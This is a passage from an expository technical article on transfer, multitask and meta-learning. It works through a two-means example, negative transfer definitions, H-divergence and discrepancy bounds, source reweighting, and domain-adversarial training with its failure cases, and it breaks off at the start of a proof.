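# Task similarity in multitask, transfer and meta-learning, and how it sets the risk of reusing knowledge

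## Tasks, risk, and when borrowed data helps or hurts

In machine learning, transfer learning means reusing what a system has learned on one problem to help with another. It can reuse raw data, learned features or the parameters of a trained model. People do it mostly because labels are expensive. A hospital with forty labelled scans, for example, might start from a model that another hospital trained on forty thousand. This often works, but sometimes the first hospital ends up with a worse model than its own forty scans would have given. The usual explanation is that the two problems were not similar enough.

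That explanation depends on what "similar" means. Researchers measure similarity through the inputs, through features that the problems share, or by running the transfer and looking at the result, and these methods do not agree. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, observed that most research had studied what to transfer and how, but had neglected when to transfer. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, still names deciding when and how to transfer as the main challenge.

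### The vocabulary

A task is a probability distribution over inputs and labels, together with a loss that scores predictions. In filtering spam from one person's email, the inputs are messages, the labels are "spam" and "not spam", and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Filtering spam for another person is a different task, because that person receives different messages and may want the newsletters that the first throws away. When a learner uses knowledge from one task on another, the first task is the source and the second is the target.

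The hypothesis class is the set of predictors the learner may choose from, such as all rules of the form "flag any message with more than c links", with one rule for each c. The risk of a rule is its expected loss on the task, meaning on future messages rather than the training set. If the rule with c = 3 gets 8 in 100 future messages wrong, its risk is 0.08. Excess risk is the rule's risk minus the risk of the best rule in the class. If the best c would still get 5 in 100 wrong, the rule with c = 3 has an excess risk of 0.03. More data can reduce the 0.03, but only a richer class can reduce the 0.05.

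The standard measure of how rich a class of classifiers is, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The link-counting rules have VC dimension 1. A single message can be flagged or not, depending on c, but no c flags a message with two links and spares one with six. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. A learner needs examples roughly in proportion to the VC dimension before its excess risk is reliably small.

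### Four settings

In multitask learning, the learner trains on labelled data from several tasks together and is evaluated on all of them. For example, a filter might be trained jointly for fifty users and evaluated on those same fifty. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) stresses that the list of tasks is finite, fixed and known in advance.

Transfer learning uses knowledge from a source task to improve performance on a target task. The learner has plenty of source data and usually a little labelled target data. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) points out that performance on the source doesn't count. Domain adaptation is the branch of transfer learning in which the question stays the same, the inputs come from a different distribution, and target labels are few or missing. A typical case is a spam filter that can read a new user's messages when the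 user has never marked one as spam.

Meta-learning uses data from many tasks and is judged on unseen tasks, each with only a handful of examples. The fifty users are now a sample, and the goal is to perform well for a fifty-first. Any guarantee about that user requires an assumption about where new tasks come from. The common choice is a probability distribution over tasks, often called the environment. Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2025) set this out formally in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*.

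*Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2023) notes that some authors separate multitask learning from transfer learning while others treat them as one field, and its own definition includes meta-learning and domain adaptation as special cases. The names matter little compared with which tasks count towards the score. A joint filter that lowers the average error over fifty users but raises it for one of them succeeds as multitask learning, but fails if that user was the target.

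### Two means

The simplest problem in which borrowed data can help or hurt is estimating a mean, with no input variables. *Data enriched linear regression* (Chen, Owen and Shi, 2013) works through it as the simplest case of a problem at Google, which had a small panel of consumers chosen by random sampling and a potentially much larger panel of people who had opted in. The large panel is cheap and gives precise estimates, but its members may not represent the population of interest.

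Suppose the target sample has n_t = 20 values and the source sample has n_s = 2,000. Every value has variance 1, and the two population means differ by Δ. The learner predicts future target values with a single number c, under squared loss, so the hypothesis class is the set of all constants. The risk of c is 1 + (c − μ)², where μ is the target mean. The 1 is the variance of the target values, which no choice of c can reduce, so the excess risk is (c − μ)².

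The average of the target values has an expected squared error of 1/20 = 0.05. The average of the source values has a variance of only 1/2,000 = 0.0005, but its expected value differs from the target mean by Δ, so its expected squared error is Δ² + 0.0005. At Δ = 0.1, this is 0.0105, about a fifth of the target-only error. At Δ = 0.5, it is 0.2505, about five times the target-only error. The two errors are equal when Δ² = 0.0495, or Δ is about 0.22.

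Nobody has to choose one sample or the other. Put weight w on the target average and 1 − w on the source average. The samples are independent and the target average is unbiased, so the cross term vanishes and the error is

w² · a + (1 − w)² · b, with a = 1/n_t and b = Δ² + 1/n_s.

Setting the derivative 2wa − 2(1 − w)b to zero gives w = b/(a + b), and substituting this value gives an error of ab/(a + b), which is smaller than both a and b for any gap. The best weight on the target is 0.17 at Δ = 0.1, with an error of about 0.0087, and 0.83 at Δ = 0.5, with an error of about 0.0417.

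| Gap Δ | Target average | Source average | All 2,020 values pooled | Best mixture | Its weight on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0105 | 0.0103 | 0.0087 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0405 | 0.0397 | 0.0224 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2505 | 0.2456 | 0.0417 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0005 | 0.9808 | 0.0476 | 0.95 |

The best mixture does as well as a target sample with 1/b extra values. At Δ = 0.1 the 2,000 source values help as much as about 95 extra target values, and at Δ = 0.5 they help only as much as 4. A bigger source barely changes this. Chen and colleagues showed that even an infinite source is equivalent to at most σ²/Δ² target observations, where σ² is the variance of a target value. That limit is 100 in the first case and 4 in the second.

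So whether a gap of 0.1 counts as "similar" depends on how much target data there is. With 100 target values, the target average has error 0.01, and the same source used alone now has a larger error. The best mixture removed 83 per cent of the target average's error with 20 target values, but removes less than 5 per cent with 2,000. The source in effect adds a fixed number of target values, however many there already are, which is why Chen and colleagues call the benefit "a small sample phenomenon". Even an accurate measure of the distance between tasks cannot settle whether to transfer unless we also know how many target examples there are.

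The best mixture never does worse than the target data alone, but its weight depends on Δ, which the learner does not know. The natural estimate of Δ is the difference between the two averages, with a standard error of √0.0505, or about 0.22. This is about the same as the break-even gap because the scarcity of target data determines both numbers. Twenty target values are therefore too few to tell reliably whether Δ is above or below break-even.

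How much this ignorance matters depends on the problem. For a single mean, a 1956 result by Charles Stein implies that no rule for choosing the weight from the data can beat the plain target average at every gap. Chen and colleagues simulated several such rules with 100 target and 1,000 source values. No rule beat another at every gap, and those that did best at small gaps tended to do worst at large ones. One obvious rule, pooling the samples unless a significance test finds that the means differ at the 5 per cent level, had the largest worst-case error, though it did best at the largest gaps. In higher dimensions, a data-driven rule can do better than using the target data alone. Chen and colleagues proved that one of their weightings beats the target-only fit at every gap when there are at least five regression coefficients to estimate, Gaussian noise and a modest amount of spare target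 data.

*The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (Chakraborty and Maity, 2026) compares the worst-case error of the best procedure that does not know the gaps with that of a procedure that knows a bound on each of them. The uninformed procedure is worse by at most a logarithmic factor when there is one source, but it can be much worse when there are two or more. In the running example, suppose two sources of 2,000 values each have means of 0 and 0.1, and the target mean equals one of them. A learner who knows which one can pool the right samples and reach an error of 0.0005. A learner who does not know has only the 20 target values to tell them apart, since the source values carry no information about which mean matches the target, and can do little better than guess the midpoint, with an error a little under 0.003. Larger sources put the uninformed learner at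 a greater relative disadvantage, because they lower only the informed learner's error. For a fixed number of sources of equal size, the penalty for not knowing the gaps grows like n_s/(d·n_t) once that ratio exceeds 1, where d is the number of coordinates in the mean.

Ignoring a good source leaves the error at 0.05, but relying on a bad one can raise it without limit. Pooling all 2,020 values gives the target sample only 1 per cent of the weight, and the error grows without bound as the gap Δ grows. Choosing a weight based on a wrong estimate of Δ is also risky. A learner who gives the target sample a weight of 0.17, believing that Δ is 0.1 when it is really 0.5, ends up with an error of about 0.17, more than three times the error from using the target values alone.

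### Negative transfer

Reuse that leaves the target risk higher than learning from target data alone is negative transfer. For years the literature got by with loose wording, that transfer can hurt "if the tasks are too dissimilar" (Rosenstein and colleagues in 2005, whom Zhang and colleagues credit with the first study). Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, supplied a definition. Let A be a learning algorithm, S the source data and T the target data, and write R_t for risk on the target. Negative transfer occurs when

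R_t(A(S, T)) > R_t(A(∅, T)),

and the difference between the two sides is the negative transfer gap. The same A stands on both sides, and that is deliberate. If a neural network trained on source and target data loses to a well-tuned decision tree trained on target data only, the fault may lie with the network and not with the source.

Under this definition, negative transfer depends on the algorithm and the size of the target sample as well as on the two tasks. At Δ = 0.5, an algorithm that averages everything it is given has a negative transfer gap of 0.2456 − 0.05, or about +0.196, while the best mixture has a gap of about −0.008 on the same tasks and data. Wang and colleagues point out that more labelled target data makes the baseline harder to beat but also helps an algorithm identify which parts of the source to rely on.

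The definition is much less useful when there are no target labels. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) notes that the baseline is then a random guess, which even a bad transfer method will beat. Zhang and colleagues add that the gap can't be computed from the available data, because that also requires labels.

Other papers use other baselines, so a reader comparing reported gains has to check which one each paper uses. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (2026) compares against the same few-shot test without pre-training. *Transferring local rib responses to new component geometries in sheet forming* (2026), a paper on metal forming, compares against a model trained from scratch on the same number of target simulations. It does not rank its models by gain, because a model that does badly from scratch can show a large gain.

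The effect of sample size depends on the baseline. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) compares linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards those of the source with regression that shrinks them towards zero. In one regime, whether the source helps does not depend on the number of target examples. The same is true in the two-means problem if w is fixed and the target average is mixed with either the source average or 0. The target term w²/n_t is the same in both cases and cancels, so the source is the better choice whenever Δ² + 1/n_s is less than μ², for any n_t. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, because the comparison here is only between shrinking towards the source and shrinking towards zero, and a learner with 10,000 target values may have no reason to shrink much towards either.

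Sloman and colleagues say negative transfer occurs when predictors closer to the source distribution make larger errors on the target than predictors further away. This compares transfer with what the learner would have predicted before seeing the source, instead of with learning from target data alone. Suppose a learner's initial guess is 2 away from the target mean, and the source average is 0.5 away. Moving to the source average cuts the squared error from 4 to 0.25, which is a gain by their standard. It is a loss by the target-only baseline, because using twenty target values would have given a squared error of 0.05.

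## Product reviews: measuring the distance between two sets of inputs

In the two-means problem, the gap between source and target was a single number, and estimating it required target values. A text classifier has thousands of input features and may have no target labels, so the gap must be measurable from the inputs alone. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines such a gap, derives an error bound from it, and compares the bound with test results on Amazon product reviews.

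The reviews covered apparel, books, DVDs, electronics, and kitchen and housewares, with apparel always the target. Each category had 1,600 labelled reviews and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled ones. Reviews with one or two stars counted as negative and those with four or five as positive, and the researchers discarded three-star reviews. They recorded how often each review used the 1,600 most frequent words and two-word phrases. Their linear classifiers gave each word or phrase a weight and predicted "positive" when the weighted sum was high enough.

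Reviewers criticize different products in different words. They might call a novel hackneyed or complain that a shirt shrank, so the training data for a classifier built on book reviews lacks some of the words that matter for apparel. But "excellent" is praise in both kinds of review, and there is probably a single classifier that does well on every product.

### Why total variation does not work

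The textbook way to compare two distributions is total variation. Take every possible set B of inputs, compare its probability under the source with its probability under the target, and keep the largest difference:

d₁ = 2 · max over B of |P_s(B) − P_t(B)|.

The distance d₁ is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. Ben-David and colleagues showed that the target risk is at most the source risk plus d₁ plus a term for how much the two labelling rules differ. This bound has two faults.

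First, nobody can estimate d₁ reliably from samples of an arbitrary distribution. Suppose we draw two samples of 5,000 apparel reviews each. Hardly any review appears in both, so the set of all reviews in the first sample has frequency 1 in that sample and about 0 in the second. The estimate is then near 2, although the true value is 0.

Second, total variation counts differences that no classifier in use could detect. For example, the classifiers might be spam rules that flag any message with more than c links. If one user's messages contain an even number of links from 0 to 98, and another's contain an odd number from 1 to 99, with each number equally likely, the two distributions never overlap, so d₁ is 2. Yet every such rule flags almost the same share of both users' mail.

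### A distance that depends on the classifiers

The remedy for both faults is to compare only the sets that a classifier in the hypothesis class H can pick out. This gives the H-divergence:

d_H = 2 · max over h in H of |P_s(h(x) = 1) − P_t(h(x) = 1)|.

For the two email users, the largest difference between the flagged shares is 0.02, so the H-divergence is twice that, 0.04. The H-divergence is never larger than total variation. If H has a finite VC dimension V, the estimate from unlabelled samples converges to the true value as the samples grow.

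The estimate itself takes only an ordinary classifier. Label every source input 0 and every target input 1, then train a classifier from H to tell them apart. The difference between the shares of target and source inputs that it labels 1 is one minus the sum of its two error rates. With samples of equal size, that sum is twice its overall error e. If e is the lowest error that any classifier in H achieves, the estimated divergence is

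2(1 − 2e).

A classifier reduced to guessing has e = 0.5 and gives a divergence of 0. One that separates the two samples perfectly gives 2.

*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006), which presents an earlier version of the theory, measured this distance for a tagger, a program that marks words as nouns, verbs and so on. The source was financial news and the target was biomedical abstracts. With the original three million features, the distance was 1.796, which means the domain classifier was wrong about 5 per cent of the time, and the tagger's error on biomedical text was 25.3 per cent. Projecting the features at random onto 200 dimensions cut the distance to 0.223, but the tagging error rose to 56.1 per cent because the projection also lost information the tagger needed. A projection learned from how words occur together in both kinds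 of text gave nearly the same distance, 0.211, and an error of 21.6 per cent. A small distance is therefore useful only if a classifier using the same features can still do the task well on the source.

### The bound and its proof

Risk is a rate of disagreement between a classifier and the labels. To carry a risk from source to target, we need to know how much a rate of disagreement can change between them. The HΔH-divergence measures this for pairs of classifiers. Write R_s(h, h′) for the probability that h and h′ disagree on a source input, and R_t(h, h′) for the same probability on a target input. Then

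d_HΔH = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |R_s(h, h′) − R_t(h, h′)|.

Two link-counting rules with different thresholds label a message differently when its link count falls between those thresholds, so this divergence compares the two users' mail over every interval of link counts.

One more quantity is necessary, because inputs alone carry no information about whether the labels agree. Let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source and target risk. That smallest sum is the joint error, λ = R_s(h*) + R_t(h*). The bound, which holds for every h in H, is

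R_t(h) ≤ R_s(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

The proof uses the triangle inequality for classification error. If h differs from the label on some input, then on that input either h differs from h* or h* differs from the label.

1. By the triangle inequality on the target, R_t(h) ≤ R_t(h*) + R_t(h, h*).
2. Moving the disagreement to the source changes it by at most half the divergence, so R_t(h, h*) ≤ R_s(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH.
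3. By the triangle inequality on the source, R_s(h, h*) ≤ R_s(h) + R_s(h*).
4. Adding these up gives R_t(h) ≤ R_s(h) + ½ d_HΔH + R_s(h*) + R_t(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

Suppose a classifier errs on 10 per cent of book reviews, the divergence between books and apparel is 0.3, and the best joint classifier errs on 5 per cent of book reviews and 7 per cent of apparel reviews. The first classifier's error on apparel is then at most 0.10 + 0.3/2 + (0.05 + 0.07) = 0.37, though it may be much lower. The divergence is also the same in both directions, so it can overstate the risk when transfer works better one way than the other.

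λ is the hardest of the three terms to work with because estimating it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a learner with enough of those would not need to adapt a source classifier. λ can also change when the learner changes the features. Many later methods train features on which the domain classifier fails, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that this can shrink the divergence while raising λ.

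Estimating the divergence from m′ unlabelled inputs of each kind adds a term to the bound, 4√((2V log(2m′) + log(2/δ))/m′), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The factor 2V appears because the regions of disagreement have at most twice the VC dimension of H. A linear classifier on 1,600 features has V = 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each product, the term is about 9.7, although the error being bounded cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews of each product.

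### Mixing source and target labels

Now suppose that some apparel reviews do have labels. The learner can minimise α times the error on the target examples plus (1 − α) times the error on the source examples. Ben-David and colleagues bounded the target risk of the resulting classifier as well. Without constants and logarithms, the bound on its excess risk is

2√(V(α²/n_t + (1 − α)²/n_s)) + 2(1 − α)A,

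where A, the total divergence, is half the estimated HΔH-divergence plus its sampling term plus λ. The first part is the noise from finite samples, and the second is the bias from using the wrong distribution. The two-means problem had the same trade-off.

With unlimited source data, 1/n_s vanishes and the bound becomes 2α√(V/n_t) + 2(1 − α)A. This is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. It is best to use only the source when √(V/n_t) is larger than A and only the target when it is smaller, with the switch at n_t = V/A². With a finite source, the best α rises gradually but reaches 1 at the same number of target examples.

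Ben-David and colleagues chose values close to those of the review data, V = 1,601 and A = 0.715. The switch then comes at 1,601/0.715², or about 3,130 target examples. Past that point, the bound favours ignoring the source however large it is. Their formula gives these best weights on the target:

| Target examples | 1,000 source examples | 10,000 source examples | 100,000 source examples |
|---|---|---|---|
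| 100 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 3,200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pooling 1,000 target and 10,000 source examples would give the target a weight of 0.09, a third of the best value. Below 3,130 target examples, the best α is always less than 1, so a small source gets a small weight rather than none. The formula therefore does not produce the second switch that the paper describes, at which a small enough source should get no weight even when target examples are few.

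The threshold is a property of the bound, and the true error may not have one. In the two-means problem, the best mixture always gave the source some weight, however many target values there were. The squared error in that problem adds the squares of the noise and the bias, which gives a smooth minimum between the two ends. The bound adds the noise and the bias without squaring them, which causes the abrupt switch.

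The figure of 3,130 also depends on the paper leaving out the theorem's constants and logarithm. With them included, the same calculation gives more than 300,000. Even in the simplified version, the bound at the threshold allows an excess risk of 1.43, so it doesn't restrict the risk.

### What the experiment showed

The researchers tested whether the bound has the right shape. They say they did not expect it to give usable numbers with so little data. They trained classifiers with different values of α and plotted the test error on apparel beside an approximation to the bound. They varied the source product in one set of plots, the number of target reviews in another, and the number of source reviews in a third.

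The two sets of curves looked alike, falling and then rising as α increased. In each case, the α that minimised the bound also gave a low test error. More distant products gave higher errors. With more target reviews, the error fell and the best α moved towards 1. The plots with different amounts of source data were also read as evidence of the switch to target data alone, though on such a plot a best α of exactly 1 looks much like one slightly below it.

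This is decent evidence that the bound ranks sources and weights sensibly, at least for reviews, but weaker evidence for the theorem as a guarantee, because the approximation departs from the theorem in several places. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. The authors set λ to zero because they thought one good classifier for all products probably exists. That is plausible for telling praise from complaint, but they could not check it from unlabelled reviews.

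The distance they used was also too small. Finding the linear classifier that best separates two samples is computationally intractable, so they trained one by the usual approximate methods. It makes more errors than the best one would, which lowers the estimated distance. A valid guarantee needs an upper bound on the HΔH-divergence, but this estimate is a lower bound on the H-divergence, which is itself a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence.

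### Discrepancy: the same idea for other losses

Suppose the task is to predict the number of stars instead of just "positive" or "negative". Two predictors can now disagree by a little or a lot, and a probability of disagreement misses this. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, built on the 2006 theory and put a general loss L in place of the disagreement. Write L_s(h, h′) for the average loss between the predictions of h and h′ on source inputs, and L_t(h, h′) for the same on target inputs. The discrepancy distance is

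disc = max over h, h′ in H of |L_s(h, h′) − L_t(h, h′)|.

When the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, this is half the HΔH-divergence, exactly the term in the earlier bound.

Two different distributions can have a discrepancy of zero. Suppose every source input is 1, every target input is −1, and the predictors are wx with w between −1 and 1. Under absolute loss, two predictors with slopes w and w′ differ by |w − w′| on either input, so the discrepancy is 0. But if the correct label is 1 in both tasks, the best slope is 1 on the source and −1 on the target. The source's best predictor is then off by 2 on the target, an error that the discrepancy can't account for.

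In the bound of Mansour and colleagues, it is the last of four terms. Let h_s and h_t be the best predictors in H for the source and the target. Then

R_t(h) ≤ R_t(h_t) + L_s(h, h_s) + disc + L_s(h_s, h_t).

The four terms of the bound are the target error of the best target predictor h_t, the difference between h and the best source predictor h_s, the discrepancy, and the difference between h_s and h_t. The proof first bounds the target error of h by the error of h_t plus the difference between h and h_t. It then measures that difference on the source instead of the target, which adds the discrepancy, and uses h_s to split it into the difference between h and h_s and the difference between h_s and h_t. In the example with inputs 1 and −1, taking h to be h_s makes the first three terms 0 and the fourth 2, so the bound equals the target error exactly.

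The earlier bound can count the same error three times. Suppose H contains a single predictor, with risk 0.2 on both tasks, and the discrepancy is 0. The four-term bound gives 0.2, which is correct, while the earlier bound adds a joint error of 0.4 to the source risk of 0.2 and gives 0.6. Mansour and colleagues showed that their four-term bound is never looser than the earlier one when the same predictor is best for both tasks. If the discrepancy is also zero, the four-term bound reduces to the standard bound for learning from a single distribution.

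Neither bound is always tighter. Suppose the best book classifier and the best apparel classifier each err on 5 per cent of their own reviews and disagree on 20 per cent of book reviews. Suppose also that a compromise classifier errs on 6 per cent of each and the discrepancy is 0. For the best book classifier, the four-term bound on apparel error is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, while the earlier bound is 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17.

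The definition works with any loss, but the four-term bound needs a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, such as absolute loss. For squared loss, which violates the inequality, Mansour and colleagues compared the predictor that a regularised kernel method learns from the source with the one it would have learned from labelled target data. If both tasks share a labelling rule that belongs to H, the losses of the two predictors at any point differ by at most a multiple of the square root of the discrepancy. *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (2026) points out that with regression losses the discrepancy can grow without bound, for example with linear predictors whose weights have no upper limit.

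### Reweighting the source

If the discrepancy is large, the learner can try to reduce it by reweighting the source examples. Mansour and colleagues proposed choosing the weights that minimise the discrepancy to the unlabelled target sample. For classification, this is a linear program. For linear regression with squared loss, it is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices that standard software can solve.

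With one input variable and threshold classifiers, the solution can be worked out by hand. Once all the points are sorted, each source point gets a weight proportional to the number of target points between it and the next source point. Reweighting doesn't work in a region with many target points and no source points, because there is nothing there to weight.

Their first experiment drew source inputs from a normal distribution centred at −1 and target inputs from one centred at +1, both with standard deviation 2. Inputs between −1 and 1 were positive, a range that no single threshold can pick out. Training on the unweighted source put the threshold at −1 with the positives above it, which misclassifies about half of the target inputs. Reweighting moved the threshold to +1 with the positives below it, which misclassifies about 16 per cent. In a second experiment, with 16 input variables,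 reweighting also lowered the error of a regularised linear regression. Both experiments used artificial data, and they call the results preliminary.

### From bounds to algorithms

The discrepancy is a maximum over all pairs of predictors, and the worst pair may contain predictors that no sensible learner would choose. In *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) argued that minimising it is therefore too cautious. Their method lets the weights on the source examples depend on the predictor. For each predictor, it finds the highest and lowest loss possible under a set of plausible target labellings, then chooses weights that make the predictor's weighted source loss equal the midpoint of the two. In their experiments, this did better than minimising the plain discrepancy.

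Choosing the weights before the predictor can also leave the predictor with little data to learn from, because the weights that minimise the discrepancy may concentrate on a few source points. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri, 2023) addresses this problem for learners that have a moderate number of labelled target examples and many more from the source. It uses a labelled discrepancy, the largest amount by which any one predictor's target risk exceeds its source risk. This covers differences in the labels as well as the inputs, so the bound has no separate λ.

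Each source and target example i has a weight q_i, and the weights add up to 1. The bound on target risk is the weighted training loss, plus the total weight on the source times the labelled discrepancy, plus terms for the richness of H and for sampling noise. The noise term shrinks as 1/Σq_i² grows, so 1/Σq_i² acts as an effective sample size. It is 1,000 when the weight is spread equally over a thousand examples and 10 when it is spread equally over ten.

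Awasthi and colleagues also proved a version of the bound that holds for a range of weights at once, so a learner can search over weights and predictors together without invalidating the guarantee. Their algorithm minimises an objective with the same terms as the bound, but it chooses the strength of each penalty by cross-validation on labelled target data instead of using the theorem's constants.

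On simulated data in which a tenth of the source examples were noise, the algorithm put most of its weight on the clean ones, which a single α for the whole source cannot do. Another experiment used an image classifier pre-trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and fine-tuned on the other four. Fine-tuning the whole network on target data alone gave an accuracy of 90.2 per cent, and including weighted source data raised this to 92.3. On a set of online comments, including weighted source data raised accuracy from 65.8 to 68.3 per cent. The gains are modest, but the method's objective follows a bound term by term.

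Another line of work uses the theory to predict how a classifier will do on unlabelled target data. The original bound is of little use for this, because half the estimated distance is already 0.90 in the tagging example. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replaced the maximum over all pairs of classifiers with a search that starts from the one already trained. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The gap between the two rates of disagreement is an upper estimate of how much the error will rise, provided it is at least as large as the gap the true labels would give. Nobody can check this condition without target labels, but it held in almost all of their tests.

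The critic's training objectives conflict where source and target inputs overlap. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, used a domain classifier to find the overlap and stopped rewarding disagreement there. They compared methods on features learned without a domain classifier, including features from ordinary training. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic gave a valid lower limit on accuracy in 98.9 per cent of cases and was off by 15 percentage points on average. The new version was valid in 93.4 per cent of cases and off by 12 points on average. Earlier estimators came closer on average, some within 7 points, but overstated accuracy more than 70 per cent of the time.

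When training had deliberately made source and target features hard to tell apart, the average error fell to 9 points for the original version and 7 for the new one, but the share of valid limits also fell, to 75 and 73 per cent. According to Mishra and Liu, the accuracies were overstated because such training can remove information that the target task needs, so the two sets of inputs overlap heavily even though the classifier does badly on the target.

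## When the inputs match but the labels do not

A learner can estimate two of the three terms in the divergence bound, the source risk and the divergence, without target labels. It can reduce both by changing the features it computes from the inputs, and domain-adversarial training does this with a neural network. This often works, but changing the features also changes the third term, the joint error λ, which the learner cannot estimate without target labels.

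### Features that a domain classifier cannot separate

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, described a network with three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers. A label predictor uses those numbers to predict the label, and a domain classifier uses them to predict whether the input came from the source or the target. Training requires labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. The objective is

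E = L_label − γ · L_domain,

where L_label is the label predictor's loss on the source examples, L_domain is the domain classifier's loss on inputs from both tasks, and γ sets the balance between them.

The feature extractor and label predictor minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it by minimising its own loss. Training is therefore a two-player game in which each update improves the domain classifier on the current features and changes those features to make the domains harder to distinguish. Implementing this takes one extra layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient on the way back.

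The objective E follows the first two terms of the bound. L_label stands in for the source risk, and the domain classifier is used to estimate the divergence. The estimate falls to 0 when the features let the domain classifier do no better than chance. This classifier must be at least as rich as the label predictor, or it could miss differences that affect the labels. E has no term for λ, so the method relies on some classifier doing well on both tasks, as Ganin and colleagues note.

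They tested it on images, with these accuracies on the target, in per cent:

| Source | Target | Ordinary training on the source | Domain-adversarial training | Training on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | The same digits over patches of colour photographs | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Computer-generated house numbers | Photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
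| Photographed house numbers (SVHN) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
| Computer-generated traffic signs | Photographed traffic signs | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

These are large gains for a method that uses no target labels. But the method did no better than ordinary training, which got about 25 per cent right, when the third row was reversed to go from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers. Ganin and colleagues suggest that a network trained on the more varied house numbers already gives the two sets of digits overlapping features, while one trained on handwritten digits gives them separate features.

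The gains on Amazon reviews were much smaller. Over twelve pairs of products, the network averaged 76.3 per cent accuracy with the domain classifier and 76.1 without it. Features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies, helped more, raising the average to 80.3 per cent without the domain classifier and 81.3 with it. Yet these features had a larger estimated divergence than the raw word counts. This is consistent with the theory, although Ganin and colleagues remark that it seems to contradict it, because the bound is only an upper limit and better features can lower the source risk and λ.

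### Two intervals

A feature map that sends every input to the same number makes source and target indistinguishable, but it also ruins the source predictions, so the failure would be visible in the source data. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) use a counterexample with one input variable to show that matching features and a low source risk together do not guarantee a low target risk.

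Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), and the label is 1 for inputs above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), and the label is 1 for inputs below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors on either task, so λ = 0.

Now suppose the feature map adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then uniform on (0, 1), so the divergence between them is zero. But the source label is now 1 for features above 1/2, while the target label is 1 for features below 1/2. At every point, a prediction that is right for one task is wrong for the other. The source and target error rates of any classifier on these features therefore sum to 1, so a classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

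Alignment has raised λ from 0 to 1. If the hypothesis class consists of intervals, it has also lowered half the divergence from 1 to 0, so the bound for a classifier with no source errors is 1 both before and after. The 1 now comes from λ, which the learner cannot estimate, instead of from the divergence, which it can. The actual error may well have risen, since an interval classifier with no source errors was wrong on at most half of the target inputs before alignment.

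A map that still adds 1 to each source input but replaces each target input x with 2 − x would have worked. The target features are again uniform on (0, 1), but mirrored, so the label is 1 above 1/2 on both tasks and λ stays at 0. E has the same value for both maps because it depends only on the source labels and on how the features are distributed. Which map the network finds depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the course of training, and no data available to the learner can show that it found the wrong one.

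The usual checks don't help either. For the reviews, Ganin and colleagues chose settings such as γ by reverse validation. They trained a classifier from source to target and used its predictions as target labels. They then trained a second classifier from those labels back to the source and tested it on the true source labels. In the two-interval example, if both runs find the bad map, the second classifier makes no errors on the source even though every predicted target label is wrong.

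*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), written at the same time as the paper by Zhao and colleagues, also shows that alignment can introduce an error the learner cannot observe. It compares domain adaptation to causal inference, which likewise often depends on assumptions about unobservable quantities.

### Unequal shares of each label

Matching the feature distributions also causes errors when one label is more common in the source than in the target. Suppose half of the source examples are positive but only a tenth of the target examples are. If the features have the same distribution in both tasks, a classifier that uses them predicts "positive" equally often in both, so its two error rates sum to at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A classifier that makes no errors on the source must therefore misclassify at least 40 per cent of the target examples.

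Zhao and colleagues proved a version of this that also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, then

R_s(h) + R_t(h) ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))².

The proof has four steps.

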